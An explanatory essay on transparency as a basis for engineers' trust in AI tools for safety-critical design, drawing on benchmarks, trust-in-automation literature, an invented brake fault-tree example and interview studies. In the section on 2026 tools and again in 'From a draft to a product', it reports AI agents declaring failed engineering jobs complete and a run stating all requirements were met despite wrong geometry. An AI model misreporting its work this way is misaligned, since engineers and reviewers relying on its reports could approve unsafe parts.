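# Transparency toward engineers as a component of trust in AI-based engineering tools

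## What does it mean for an engineer to trust an AI tool?

An AI-based engineering tool is software that uses artificial intelligence to produce or check engineering work, such as requirements, models, code, part geometry or safety analyses. Engineers in aviation, car making, medical devices and energy now use such tools on safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill, injure or cause serious damage. The tools help to draft the documents and designs for an aircraft or car rather than control it in operation, so a mistake in their output causes harm late, and far from the person who missed it. How far an engineer should trust such a tool depends on how good it is, and the engineer's ability to judge that depends largely on transparency, meaning the information the tool gives its user about its outputs, reasons, evidence and limits.

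### What the tools do in 2026

Engineers commonly use AI tools to draft models from written requirements. Systems engineers often describe a product in SysML, a standard graphical language for a system's parts and behavior, and drawing the diagrams by hand is slow. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a literature review, reports that a tool called TTool-AI produced diagrams as good as or better than those of Master's-level students in far less time, although aircraft programs don't usually judge models against students' work. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) cites earlier findings of inconsistencies and hallucinations (invented content) in generated behavior models. It also reports that repeated automatic repair makes the files much more likely to parse, though a file that parses can still describe the system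 incorrectly.

In *A Decade of AI and Systems Engineering* (2026), an issue of INCOSE's professional magazine for systems engineers, Szajnfarber, McDermott and Sitterle think that turning plain language into formal models can shorten the work by orders of magnitude. They are less enthusiastic about generated requirements. First drafts can help, but they often lack context and need rework, "which requires more (not less) expertise to do well".

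The same three authors write that software work has moved within a few years from manual coding toward AI-assisted architecture. Computer-aided design (CAD) is going the same way. *AI is my CAD Co-Pilot* (Grabowski, 2026) describes an industry suddenly full of assistants and text-to-geometry generators. The best measure of what these tools can do is *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI models in 26 professional engineering programs, using automatic checkers to reopen and measure each finished file. It ran seven models of mid-2026 on 306 tasks, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored 44.7 out of 100. How the models failed matters more for trust than how they scored. Claude Opus 5 reported the job as complete at the end of 74% of its failed runs, and the runner-up, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 87% of its own.

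Hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, is the most delicate of these uses. Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how well the people involved could avoid the harm). A fixed table converts the three ratings into a safety level from A to D, or into "QM", which requires only ordinary quality management. The level determines how strict later safety requirements must be. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on cases from a set of 3,000 industrial analyses, all about one malfunction, unintended drive force. The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly. In assigning the safety level, the best model scored 0.261 on a scale where 1 is perfect and rare levels count as much as common ones,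 while a crude set of hand-written rules scored 0.171. Wu and colleagues reasonably call the hazard descriptions plausible, but the best score for matching the experts' chain of cause and effect was only 0.200 out of 1.

### From a draft to a product

In one SAFARI case, a car is traveling at 40 km/h and already slowing, with a pedestrian or cyclist crossing 33 meters ahead. The experts judged the situation easy to control and arrived at level B. A model got severity and exposure right but rated the situation hard to control, and that one error raised the result two levels, to D.

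That error costs money because level D demands more rigor than the case needs. The dangerous errors are ratings that are too low. Across the nine models, 14.9% of the cases that experts had placed at A, B or C were rated QM. The share rose to 41.0% when Wu and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning before answering, so visible reasoning does not always improve results.

Suppose one of those ratings reaches a reviewer. The description reads well, the list of people at risk is complete, and the rating is one of several hundred in a column. The reviewer approves it. The table converts the ratings into a level without further judgment, and other engineers write requirements to suit that level. Testers then confirm that the product meets those requirements, so nobody after the reviewer has much reason to re-examine the rating.

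*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the same thing in software. A developer approves an AI-drafted architecture once and never rereads it, while a second AI agent writes code on top of it. The developer still depends on the architecture through that code, so an assumption that was harmless while the design was under discussion now matters. *EngiWorld* contains a smaller case, in which one run gave a mounting hole a role that did not match the source circuit board, but the run's final report stated that all requirements were met. Anyone who read the report without checking the geometry would have approved the part.

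Some errors come from outside the AI model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies a standard hazard-analysis method to an AI hazard-analysis tool and finds a model call that nobody logged, two documents attributed to different model versions without anyone noticing, and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is the engineer's willingness to depend on the tool when a mistake would matter. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that would justify that willingness if the tool had them. Reliance is what the engineer does with an output, whether accepting, changing, checking or rejecting it.

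Trust, trustworthiness and reliance can easily occur separately. Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, point out that people may trust an untrustworthy system, and may refuse to trust a sound one because they cannot see how it behaves. The difference between trust and reliance is less obvious. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, the standard review of the subject, describe operators who trust an automatic system and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on. Engineers probably do the reverse more often, accepting a draft they doubt because the design review is tomorrow. A study that counts accepted outputs therefore measures reliance, and is only indirect evidence of trust.

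Lee and See would object to the word "willingness". In their scheme, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behavior. They class trust as an attitude, so willingness, which is an intention, comes after it. But the 1995 definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which Lee and See call the most widely used, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. For engineering tools, the difference matters little as long as nobody confuses trust with reliance.

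People in different roles also judge trustworthiness by different evidence. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Szajnfarber, 2024) contrasts three of them. Developers want to see the mathematics, domain experts want the tool's answers to match their own often enough, and end users want a reputable third party to have certified it. An engineer using an AI tool is mostly in the domain expert's position. Agreement is a reasonable test for work the engineer could have done alone, but it fails when nobody can picture the answer beforehand, a case Szajnfarber also raises. It also favors a tool that misses the same things the engineer does.

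### Too much trust and too little

Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the tool is for the task at hand. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. The corresponding errors in behavior are over-reliance (accepting wrong outputs) and under-reliance (rejecting correct ones). Both have a long history outside AI. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours, and paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and missed the benefits of automation.

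Calibrating trust is harder than choosing a sensible overall level. Lee and See also require resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely trust follows changes in the tool's capability. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time, instead of to the whole system. Trust in engineering tools needs to be quite specific. Compared with their scores on single-program tasks in the same software, the agents in *EngiWorld* scored 68% as high when they had to work from drawings and 11% as high when they had to pass work between programs. An engineer who trusts the tool equally for both jobs will be wrong about one of them. Trust also needs to be specific to a time, because a supplier can replace the underlying model from one week to the next.

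In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley described four ways people deal with automation, including use, misuse and disuse. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it, which they commonly trace to false alarms that arise when designers ignore how rare the fault is. Suppose an AI checker reviews 1,000 requirements, of which 10 are defective. It catches nine of the defective ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, so about 50 of its 59 or so flags are false. An engineer would have some reason to stop reading the flags, but would then miss the nine real defects the checker caught.

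People tend to forget the term "abuse," which describes designers and managers automating a function without considering the effect on the people who work with it. Those people are left with whatever tasks remain. A company would fit this description if it introduced a drafting tool, shortened the review schedule because drafting was now faster, and left its engineers to check the output in less time. No display can fix this problem, because the engineers' poor reliance on the tool began with the company's decision.

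### What an engineer can base trust on

Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting automation into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does now and has done in the past. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether they intended it for the present use. They argue that trust based on only one of these is fragile and that it holds up better when based on several. People also infer one from another, for instance when they take a good record as a sign that the method is sound.

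Performance, process and purpose all give engineers weak grounds for trusting AI tools, though not equally weak. A record of performance exists only if somebody kept one for this kind of task, and a benchmark on one malfunction in cars is weak evidence about infusion pumps. Process gives even less support, because Lee and See expected operators to trust automation whose algorithms they could understand, and nobody can understand a large language model in that way. Purpose helps somewhat when a vendor built the tool for hazard analysis, but very little when an engineer pastes a scenario into a general chatbot. A good record is also weaker evidence of a sound method than it was for an autopilot, since a model that names every person at risk can still misjudge controllability.

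Lee and See note in passing that people trust engineers more because of the education and regulation behind the role than because of any individual's ability. An AI tool has no such backing unless a safety standard has accepted it for a defined use. The engineer therefore needs information about the tool itself. Lee and See warn that providing this information does not guarantee well-calibrated trust, because people must also be able to absorb it.

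### Six components

Three frameworks from 2026 list what a trustworthy AI system needs. In February, Aleti and colleagues proposed dimensions for AI software engineers, including epistemic humility, which means that the system communicates its uncertainty and limits. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, a July survey by Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, names five dimensions. It mostly covers AI that acts inside power grids, vehicles and networks, so its list needs some adjustment to fit a design tool. In November, Pranav V and colleagues organized trust around three questions: why trust (who relies on whom), what trust (how much autonomy the agent has, and whether its output outlives the session) and how much trust (which of five properties must hold, and on what evidence).

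The three differ more in vocabulary than in content. All three call for correct work, steady behavior and some way for people to see and trace what happened, but they differ on where checking belongs. Pranav V and colleagues include transparency in verifiability, while Aleti and colleagues put auditability under transparency and accountability. It seems better to keep transparency and checking separate, because a tool can explain a judgment that nobody can test, and an opaque tool can produce a proof that an independent checker accepts. None of the three gives human oversight its own heading, but *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) makes it one of three pillars, beside transparency and accountability.

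Six components cover most of this ground:

- Competence: the tool's outputs are right for the task, in the project that will use them.
- Robustness: the quality of the outputs holds when the wording, the inputs or the conditions change, and when someone runs the same task again.
- Transparency: the tool lets its user know about its outputs, reasons, evidence and limits, in a form the user can act on.
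- Verifiability: someone can check an output against a stated requirement by test, analysis, proof or review.
- Accountability: an identifiable person or organization answers for the result, and records show how it came about.
- Human oversight: a person with enough time, knowledge and authority can change or stop an output before it takes effect.

| Component | Al-Refai and colleagues | Aleti and colleagues | Pranav V and colleagues |
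|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Safety and constraint satisfaction, in part | Technical quality | Functional adequacy; contextual groundedness |
| Robustness | Robustness and reliability | Technical quality | Stability |
| Transparency | Transparency and interpretability | Transparency; epistemic humility | Within verifiability |
| Verifiability | Within auditability | Within transparency and accountability | Verifiability |
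| Accountability | Accountability and auditability | Accountability | Within verifiability |
| Human oversight | Within transparency and accountability | No separate dimension | Assistive or delegated use |

The six leave out privacy, most of security, and ethical alignment, which matter but less directly affect whether an engineer can judge a given output. They also leave out what Pranav V and colleagues call failure impact, because the severity of a failure depends on the product as much as on the tool. All three frameworks are based on argument and a reading of the literature, and none includes a test of whether a tool that satisfies the list leads engineers to trust it to the right degree.

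A list also doesn't show how its items affect one another, and Al-Refai and colleagues acknowledge that their dimensions are not independent checkboxes. Pranav V and colleagues develop this point furthest. In their example, if a developer reads a software patch before accepting it, its correctness and fit with the surrounding code matter most, but if an agent commits the same patch unread, the potential harm from an unnoticed failure matters most. They also trace dependencies between properties, such as how weak robustness reduces verifiability, because you learn little from checking one run if the next behaves differently. This applies less to trust in the artifact than to trust in the tool, since a bracket's inspection remains valid even if the tool's next run behaves differently.

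Other dependencies involve the reviewer. Aleti and colleagues argue that developers cannot inspect everything an agent produces, and that asking them to do so causes overload and review fatigue. More disclosure can therefore weaken oversight unless someone selects what to show. A more competent tool may also weaken oversight because it leaves fewer errors to find, and Parasuraman and Riley count reliability and consistency among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation.

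## What does a tool have to make visible to count as transparent?

Human-system transparency is a fuller name for the transparency already described, which is information about a tool's outputs, reasons, evidence and limits that its user can act on. This is a working definition, since the phrase doesn't seem to have a standard one. The nearest official text is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), an international standard under which an AI system is transparent if stakeholders receive relevant information about it. Stakeholders include regulators and society at large, and the information can range from intended purposes and functional limitations to labor practices and environmental effects. An engineer looking at a draft needs only a little of this, but also needs facts about that particular draft, which no general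 description of the tool can contain.

Researchers disagree about whether transparency belongs to the tool or to its user. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, treat it as a quality of the interface. A report from DST Group, the Australian defense research agency, cites their work but describes transparency as the operator's awareness of what the system does and intends. It seems better to treat it as a property of the tool, judged by what a competent user could learn in the time available, because if it were awareness, a tool would become less transparent whenever its user got tired. People who build AI systems also use the word differently. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, a 2026 study of early adopters who build systems out of several language models, transparency could mean a package of code for recreating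 a result or a plain account of what the tool can't do.

### Explainable to whom, and about what

The most careful definitions are of explainability, which is narrower than transparency. In *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) reviewed 229 papers and debated the competing definitions with philosophers and psychologists. They defined a system as explainable if and only if some explainer can give a particular addressee information that enables them to understand a particular aspect of the system in a particular context. On this view, anyone who calls a system explainable must also specify the addressee, the aspect and the context.

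*Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (Shah, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to tools that turn written requirements into design diagrams. One example is a sequence diagram, which shows the parts of a system as vertical lines and the messages between them as arrows, in time order from top to bottom. The system to explain is the tool that drafts the diagram. The aspect might be why an arrow runs from the pedal sensor to the brake controller. The addressee is the requirements engineer who will sign the diagram, and the context is a design review under ISO 26262. The explainer could be a side panel that shows the requirement behind each arrow.

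Now suppose that one requirement calls for a driver warning when the sensor fails, but the diagram has no arrow for that warning. The panel explains only the arrows that the tool drew, so it can't explain why this one is missing.

What a tool has to make visible also depends on who needs the information. Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2 transparency* lists five groups with different needs, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. An investigator may want every logged step, while the engineer wants to know whether to accept the diagram. Chazette and colleagues also count time pressure and the stakes as part of the context, so an explanation that works when an engineer has time to read it may fail the night before a release.

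The definition leaves open who or what gives the explanation. Its forerunner, *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019), allows the explanation to come from another system or a human expert, and Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, separate the explaining system from the explained system in their own version. This is sensible when one program explains another. On a generous reading, however, a tool would count as explainable because somebody at the supplier could explain it over the phone. The 2019 paper rules out explanations that exist only in theory, but transparency should also require that the information reach the user through the tool or something supplied with it.

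Understanding also has to be correct. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) requires an explanation to be accurate to the underlying model, as well as understandable to its audience and fit for its purpose. Chazette and colleagues could fairly reply that someone who believes a false explanation of a diagram doesn't understand it. But they also suggest measuring understanding with questionnaires, and people convinced by a false explanation could do well on some of them.

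### From operators to reviewers

Human-factors researchers have mostly studied people who supervise a machine while it runs. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US report mainly about military uses, divides transparency into display transparency, which gives a person a real-time understanding of what the AI is doing, and explainability, which provides the logic and factors behind an action or recommendation afterward. The committee thought that people under time pressure decide from the display, while explanations mostly help them predict the system better next time. When there is time to read, both can affect the decision. An engineer reviewing a finished analysis usually has some time, so explanations ought to matter more there than in a control room.

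Chen and colleagues divide the content into three levels, modeled on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives a situation, comprehends it and projects what comes next:

- Level 1: the system's current state, goals and proposed actions.
- Level 2: its reasoning, and the constraints it takes into account.
- Level 3: the outcomes it predicts, with their likelihood and uncertainty.

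A display doesn't always need all three. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may decide well enough from the proposed action and the predicted outcome, without the reasoning. In one experiment that the National Academies describe, showing the reasoning raised correct use of the system's advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Showing uncertainty as well raised correct use by only 2%, but correct rejection by a further 14%. The participants were operators, not design engineers, but much of a reviewer's job is also to reject bad drafts.

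Level 2 applies to engineering review almost unchanged, and an engineer has less excuse for skipping it. Level 1 requires less, because the draft doesn't change during review and nobody needs a live status display, although a list of what the tool changed since the last version serves a similar purpose. Level 3 needs the most adaptation, because the consequences of a wrong safety analysis may appear years later and a prediction of what happens next is of little use. It would be more useful to show the engineer which parts of the draft are least reliable and which later documents depend on them.

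In *Being Transparent about Transparency*, Lyons (2013) thought this line of work was too narrow because it covered only what a robot conveys about itself. Lyons thought a robot should also convey what it has registered about the human, including the division of tasks, the level of autonomy in force, and the person's mental, emotional and physical state. A drafting tool has little reason to report its reviewer's emotional state. It is more useful for the tool to report what it has assumed about the reviewer, for instance that they will confirm the failure rates later.

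The division of work probably matters even more for a document than for a robot, because readers can't tell from the page that nobody ran a check. People who never saw the tool run will also use its output, and a display that disappears at the end of the session won't help them. The National Academies' concern about remote updates that operators barely hear about applies to both settings. If a supplier changes the model between two drafts, the engineer needs to know before comparing them.

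### Four things that are easily confused with transparency

In machine learning, "transparent" usually describes a model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) calls a model transparent if people can understand it by itself, and defines interpretability as the degree to which a model makes sense to a human observer. A short decision tree is transparent in this sense, but no tool built on a large language model could be, because people can't understand such a model by itself. But engineers rarely need to understand the model. An engineer who sees that the tool read revision C of a wiring diagram, when revision D exists, has enough reason to send the draft back without knowing how neural networks work.

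Openness means that a supplier publishes the code or the weights, the numbers that a model learned in training. The ISO/IEC standard lists access to internal elements as just one item in a long taxonomy. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defense research agency DARPA, cites the computer scientist Ed Felten's distinction between algorithms that are opaque because their owners keep them secret and those that are opaque because they are too complex for a layperson to follow. Publishing an algorithm removes the secrecy, but a layperson may still find it too complex to follow.

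Traceability is a recorded link between a requirement and the parts of the design that address it. An engineer can use the link to see where something came from, but not why the tool drew a particular conclusion from that source or whether the conclusion is sound.

Disclosing that AI was involved is a different matter, because the information comes from the user. *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024) observes that research on AI transparency has mostly treated users as recipients of information, whereas it studies users who don't disclose that they used AI. An engineer who labels an analysis "AI-drafted" informs the safety assessor, and may be legally required to, but learns nothing new about the analysis.

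Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, groups transparency, interpretability and verification as "assurances", meaning any property or behavior of an AI system that affects a user's trust. This category may help a designer who wants to influence trust, but it is too broad for judging transparency, because neat formatting would count as an assurance even though it gives the engineer no information.

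### An invented example: the brake controller

Suppose a company developing an electronic brake controller has an AI tool draft a fault tree, a diagram that works down from one unwanted event to the failures that could cause it. Here, the unwanted event is that the driver presses the pedal and the car doesn't brake. Any one of the failures under an OR gate is enough to cause the event above it, while those under an AND gate must all happen together.

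One branch covers loss of the pedal signal. The car has two pedal sensors, so the tool places their failures under an AND gate. It assigns each sensor a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during the analysis period, multiplies the two probabilities, and reports 1 in 100 million for the branch.

That multiplication is valid only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose both draw power through one connector, which has a 1 in a million chance of failing in the same period. The probability for the branch is then about 1 in a million, roughly a hundred times the reported figure. The connector appears in the wiring diagram, but nobody gave the tool that diagram. The draft still looks finished, and its arithmetic is correct.

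| Subject | What the engineer needs to see | What the engineer can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The exact event and driving conditions covered; which boxes are new, changed or copied from an earlier project | Confirm that this is the right tree, and start with the new parts |
| Reasons | Why the sensors are under an AND gate, with the independence assumption in plain words | Test the assumption against the wiring |
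| Evidence | The document and revision behind each box; the source of each failure rate; any box without a source | Open the source, or replace a guessed rate |
| Limits | No wiring diagram supplied; no search for shared causes of failure; no test record for brake electronics | Supply the diagram, or search for shared causes by hand |
| Work done | The model version; the checks that ran and their results; the checks left to a person | Plan the review without assuming that someone else did it |

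The working definition has no separate place for the work done. It could go under evidence, but engineers would easily overlook it there, so Lyons's division of work seems a good reason to give it its own row.

One problem with the reasons row is that the reason a tool states may not be what led the model to draw an AND gate. The harm is limited in this case because the engineer can check the wiring to see whether the sensors are independent, wherever the claim came from.

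The limits row works only if it is specific. A note that the wiring diagram is missing gives the engineer something to act on, whereas a notice that AI can make mistakes applies equally to every box in the tree. An engineer who reads about the missing diagram should also trust this branch less. Chen and colleagues say they don't expect trust to rise with transparency, since information about an unreliable system should lower it.

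### Hard cases

Suppose the supplier of the brake tool publishes everything, including the code, training data and weights. Alarcon and Capiola point out in *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* that a deep network can have too many nodes for a person to understand all the information, even if someone provided it. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) would describe this case differently. It gives the example of an object falling from a table, which is transparent in itself, although how well an observer understands it depends on how much physics they know. By analogy, the open model would be transparent, but the engineer wouldn't know enough to understand it.

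That seems the wrong way to judge a working tool. No realistic amount of training would let a brake engineer trace an AND gate back through billions of weights, so the open model is not transparent under the working definition. Openness is still useful in practice, because a company can keep a fixed copy of the model and researchers can build explanation tools on it. Those tools would add to transparency once engineers had them.

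Now suppose the supplier reveals nothing about the model, but every box in the tree links to the right sentence in the right revision. This closed tool is far more transparent to the engineer than the open one, because each link takes a minute to check. But the links show only the evidence for each box. Links from the two sensors to their data sheets don't justify the AND gate, and the shared connector has no link because it has no box. Perfect links could even make that omission harder to catch, if checking a column of correct references feels like reviewing the tree.

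The supplier could also list the source passages that no box refers to. This would expose a requirement the tool had skipped, but not the connector, because the wiring diagram was never among the sources. The tool is transparent about where its boxes came from, but not about its reasoning or its limits.

A tool can also fail by showing too much. If the full tree has 240 boxes and the tool displays a reason, a source, a confidence figure and a log for each, reading it all at 90 seconds a box takes six hours. In a two-hour review meeting, an engineer reading the boxes in order would not reach the note about the missing wiring diagram, which is beside box 170. The National Academies report borrows the word "soliloquies" for explanations that recite a system's entire chain of reasoning. Chazette and colleagues list excessive information among the ways explanations harm usability. By their definition,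 this display doesn't explain the tree, because it doesn't enable the engineer to understand it in that meeting.

A tool used on a brake system should keep the full record, but it doesn't have to put all of it on the first screen. An accident investigator would want the full log, and a safety engineer may have reason to spend the six hours on it. Mueller and colleagues draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation to argue that choosing what not to explain is critical. For the brake tree, the first screen could show missing documents, boxes without a source, and AND gates whose independence nobody has confirmed. If that leaves 12 boxes, the engineer can read them in 18 minutes.

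Choosing what to show first is therefore also a safety judgment. If the tool ranked boxes by the model's confidence, the pedal sensors might well appear near the bottom, because nothing in the documents the model received gave a reason to doubt them. So the engineer needs to see the ranking rule and be able to sort the tree by a different one.

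## What do engineers in regulated industries say their AI tools leave unexplained?

The missing driver warning and the shared connector were invented examples, but engineers have described similar real omissions. The fullest accounts come from Shah and colleagues, who interviewed ten requirements engineers from aerospace, automotive, medical devices, energy and other regulated industries. All ten had used AI tools to turn written requirements into design diagrams, and three had stopped. Including those three was a good decision, because a survey of current users would miss people who abandoned a tool because it was bad.

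### Missing parts and wrong parts

Nine of the ten engineers interviewed complained about outputs that the tool didn't explain. An engineer from the medical-device industry had supplied a requirement that "clearly stated that the system should pause", but the tool left the pause out of its diagram without warning. An engineer in car manufacturing found that sequence diagrams were missing interactions between the braking system and the central controller, again without any warning. In both cases, a list of uncovered requirements would have been more useful than an explanation of what the tool drew.

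Other complaints were about errors. One tool's diagram showed a car's electronic stability control directly controlling the brakes, which the engineer said was not how modern vehicles work. An energy engineer described confusion over "load balancer", which redistributes electrical load in a power grid but directs network traffic in ordinary software. Shah and colleagues attribute these problems to a lack of explainability, which seems doubtful. Their research question asked what challenges engineers face "due to the lack of explainability", so the interviews may well have encouraged people to describe a wrong diagram as an unexplained one.

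Explanation matters more when a tool has to fill a gap in the requirements. In medical software, one tool assumed a default for how long the system should wait before escalating an alert. If the requirements gave no figure, the tool had to pick one or leave a blank, but a note marking the number as an assumption would have let the engineer find it immediately.

### Checking a draft that has no author

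Since the tools gave no reasons, the engineers checked their outputs by hand. A telecommunications team planned two weeks for a design phase but needed nearly six, and its engineer blamed the delay on manual validation. Shah and colleagues give planned and actual durations only for this project, and the two-week plan may already have assumed that the tool would save time. An industrial-automation engineer said that double-checking outputs took the team longer than doing the work manually would have. Some organizations added a formal "Tool Output Validation" phase to their project plans.

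The methods they describe make the delays believable. One team compared the generated diagram with a reference diagram that people had drawn by hand. Generating a diagram doesn't save engineers much if they need a handmade one to check it. Several engineers traced every element to a requirement using a traceability matrix, a table that pairs requirements with parts of the design. The car-manufacturing engineer's team also tried rewording requirements to get better diagrams, with inconsistent results.

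A careful team would check a junior colleague's draft in much the same way, but the colleague could answer questions. When two engineers read a generated diagram differently, they had no author to ask, and an aerospace engineer remembered "multiple heated debates" on one project. Managers didn't always notice the problem. An automotive engineer who had stopped using the tools said that management loved getting diagrams in minutes, but that engineers were the ones who used them.

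An energy engineer's team did not share generated diagrams with any outside stakeholders "because we can't explain them properly". This may be the most serious complaint in the study, because even a correct diagram is of little use in an audit if nobody can defend it.

### The features engineers asked for

Shah and colleagues turned the complaints into a list of features. The engineers were fairly specific about what they wanted.

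| Feature | What the engineer would get | Complaint behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Source tracing | A link from each element to the exact sentence behind it | Tracing every element by hand |
| Justifications | A reason for including, changing or omitting an element, in the industry's own terms | Guessing at the tool's logic |
| Domain adaptation | Outputs that follow the industry's vocabulary, architectures and standards | Misread terms such as "load balancer" |
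| Compliance checks | Warnings about gaps against standards while drafting, and a report for auditors | Days of checking diagrams against standards |
| Team features | Comments, version history and discussions attached to the diagram | Colleagues reading one diagram in different ways |
| Live updates | The effect of a changed requirement, shown at once | Regenerating the whole diagram after each change |
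| Views by role | Different detail for architects, developers and compliance specialists | Poor communication between roles |

They considered source tracing the most important of these. The aerospace engineer expected it to save "days, or even weeks, of work", but Shah and colleagues didn't test this by timing anyone using a tool with the feature.

Justifications are riskier. The industrial-automation engineer, for example, imagined a tool that suggests removing a synchronization step, and said it should add that in IEC 61131-3 systems "redundancy is required for safety verification". IEC 61131-3 is a standard for the programming languages of industrial controllers, so it is unlikely to contain a redundancy requirement. But the sentence sounds like a good justification, and a busy reviewer would probably accept it. A tool that names a standard should therefore also link to the relevant clause.

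The list includes no request for the tool to report its confidence or where it tends to fail. Perhaps the engineers already assumed it could fail anywhere. Several said they treated every output as a rough draft.

It is unknown how common these complaints are. Shah and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn and interviewed whoever agreed, so a complaint shared by nine out of ten people in the sample may not be shared by 90% of requirements engineers. They heard no new themes after six interviews, which is some evidence that the list of complaints is fairly complete, but not that each one is widespread. They also relied on what people remembered and didn't watch anyone work.

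### Chip designers and the context they couldn't see

Engineers who design computer chips had different complaints. *Controlling Context* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten hardware and seven software engineers who used their company's internal chatbots. None of them saw inaccuracy as a reason to avoid the tools, although the researchers, who worked at Intel, had expected accuracy to be the main worry. The engineers relied on verification, which already takes up more than half of the effort in chip development, to catch both human and AI mistakes.

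The engineers complained that they had trouble getting a usable answer at all. Eleven said the tools misread documents, for example by answering from the neighboring cell of a table or from a footnote instead of the main text. Nine got answers too generic to use, such as the general steps for solving a problem instead of the solution. Six reported trouble with company-specific language.

The engineers repaired such outputs mostly by controlling the context, meaning everything the model receives along with the question. They broke work into pieces and asked for one function at a time. One engineer got good results with 10 to 20 lines of code, but found that the tool could start "going off the rails" with 100. They reworded a request several times until the answer improved. They also stated what a colleague would already know, such as their job and their team's coding style.

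Much of this was guesswork, because the engineers couldn't see the context they were trying to control. Tool developers often attach hidden instructions, which Moss and colleagues call metaprompts, to a user's request. In their example, an engineer tries to draft an email to a team of scientists and keeps getting text that is too simple, because a hidden instruction tells the model to write at a grade-school level. The engineer could keep rewording the request without finding the cause. It was also unclear how long an instruction lasted. One software engineer used to describe their role and the task in detail in every prompt, then noticed that after the first one the tool "seems to maintain that initial understanding" for the rest of the conversation.

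Moss and colleagues recommend showing users the metaprompts, whatever persists from one prompt to the next, and how uncertain both the request and the answer are. They also note that engineers value knowing when a tool has no relevant data, so that they can look elsewhere. These recommendations are more the researchers' conclusions from the interviews than demands from the engineers. When the researchers coded the transcripts, they recorded transparency as a trouble with a count of only two.

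Chip designers could worry less about errors than requirements engineers did, largely because their work is easier to test. A simulator or test suite will often expose a faulty function, but a requirements diagram relies mostly on human review. The choice of participants also matters. Moss and colleagues selected heavy users, whose use of the tools had produced more than 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in 30 days. This excluded anyone who had given up on the tools. Interviewees may also have been polite about tools their own employer had built.

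Even among these confident users, eight of the 17 doubted that a novice engineer would spot inaccurate outputs. A company that hires fewer junior engineers because the tools do their work would eventually run short of people who can check the tools' outputs.

### Citations, approval and easy checking

In *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) asked about a concept for a tool that would use AI agents to check a project's requirements against the EU AI Act. They interviewed ten experts, half of them academics, and used the answers to design a survey, which 15 people completed. Only three worked in manufacturing or in IT for manufacturers, and most of the others came from research, consulting and software, so the results are more representative of people who think about AI rules than of engineers working on a safety-critical product.

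The respondents were more willing to delegate drafting than legal judgment. Twelve would let AI agents draft and structure requirements, and six saw potential in using them to match the Act's obligations to project documents. When asked what would make them trust such a tool, ten chose human oversight and nine chose faithful source citations. Eight preferred a "co-pilot" that always needs a person's approval, and seven wanted audit logs that nobody could alter. The requirements engineers among them tended to put traceability and accurate citations first, as those in Shah and colleagues' study did.

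Most respondents would accept an error rate of up to 10%. If a tool drafted 300 requirements at that rate, 30 would be wrong, and the engineer wouldn't know which ones. A citation beside each requirement would at least give the engineer a place to start checking.

The *Developer Survey 2026* from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, covers software developers in general and has a much larger sample, with 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Of the 14,304 people who answered the question about trust, 48.0% chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Another 16.3% trusted AI only for low-risk tasks, and 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important work decisions. Stack Overflow reports that 87% now have some level of trust, up from 31% a year earlier. That total includes everyone whose trust depends on easy checking or low stakes, so much of the increase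 is probably due to how the site counted.

In the same survey, 93% of those who answered a question about citing sources called it at least somewhat important. Stack Overflow has an interest in that result, and its *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) includes a complaint that AI tools don't always credit the people whose answers they use. But requirements engineers and respondents to Lai and colleagues' survey, who have no such interest, gave similar answers, and it is hard to think of a reason to oppose citations.

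Evidence from safety-critical software is scarcer but more relevant. *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes a coding assistant that developers at the automotive supplier AUMOVIO tried on active projects. The assistant could generate code or check it against the requirements it must meet. Developers used the verification function most, both on their own existing code and on code the assistant had written. They didn't fully trust the output despite its good scores, and they wanted to know the limits within which the automated verdict held.

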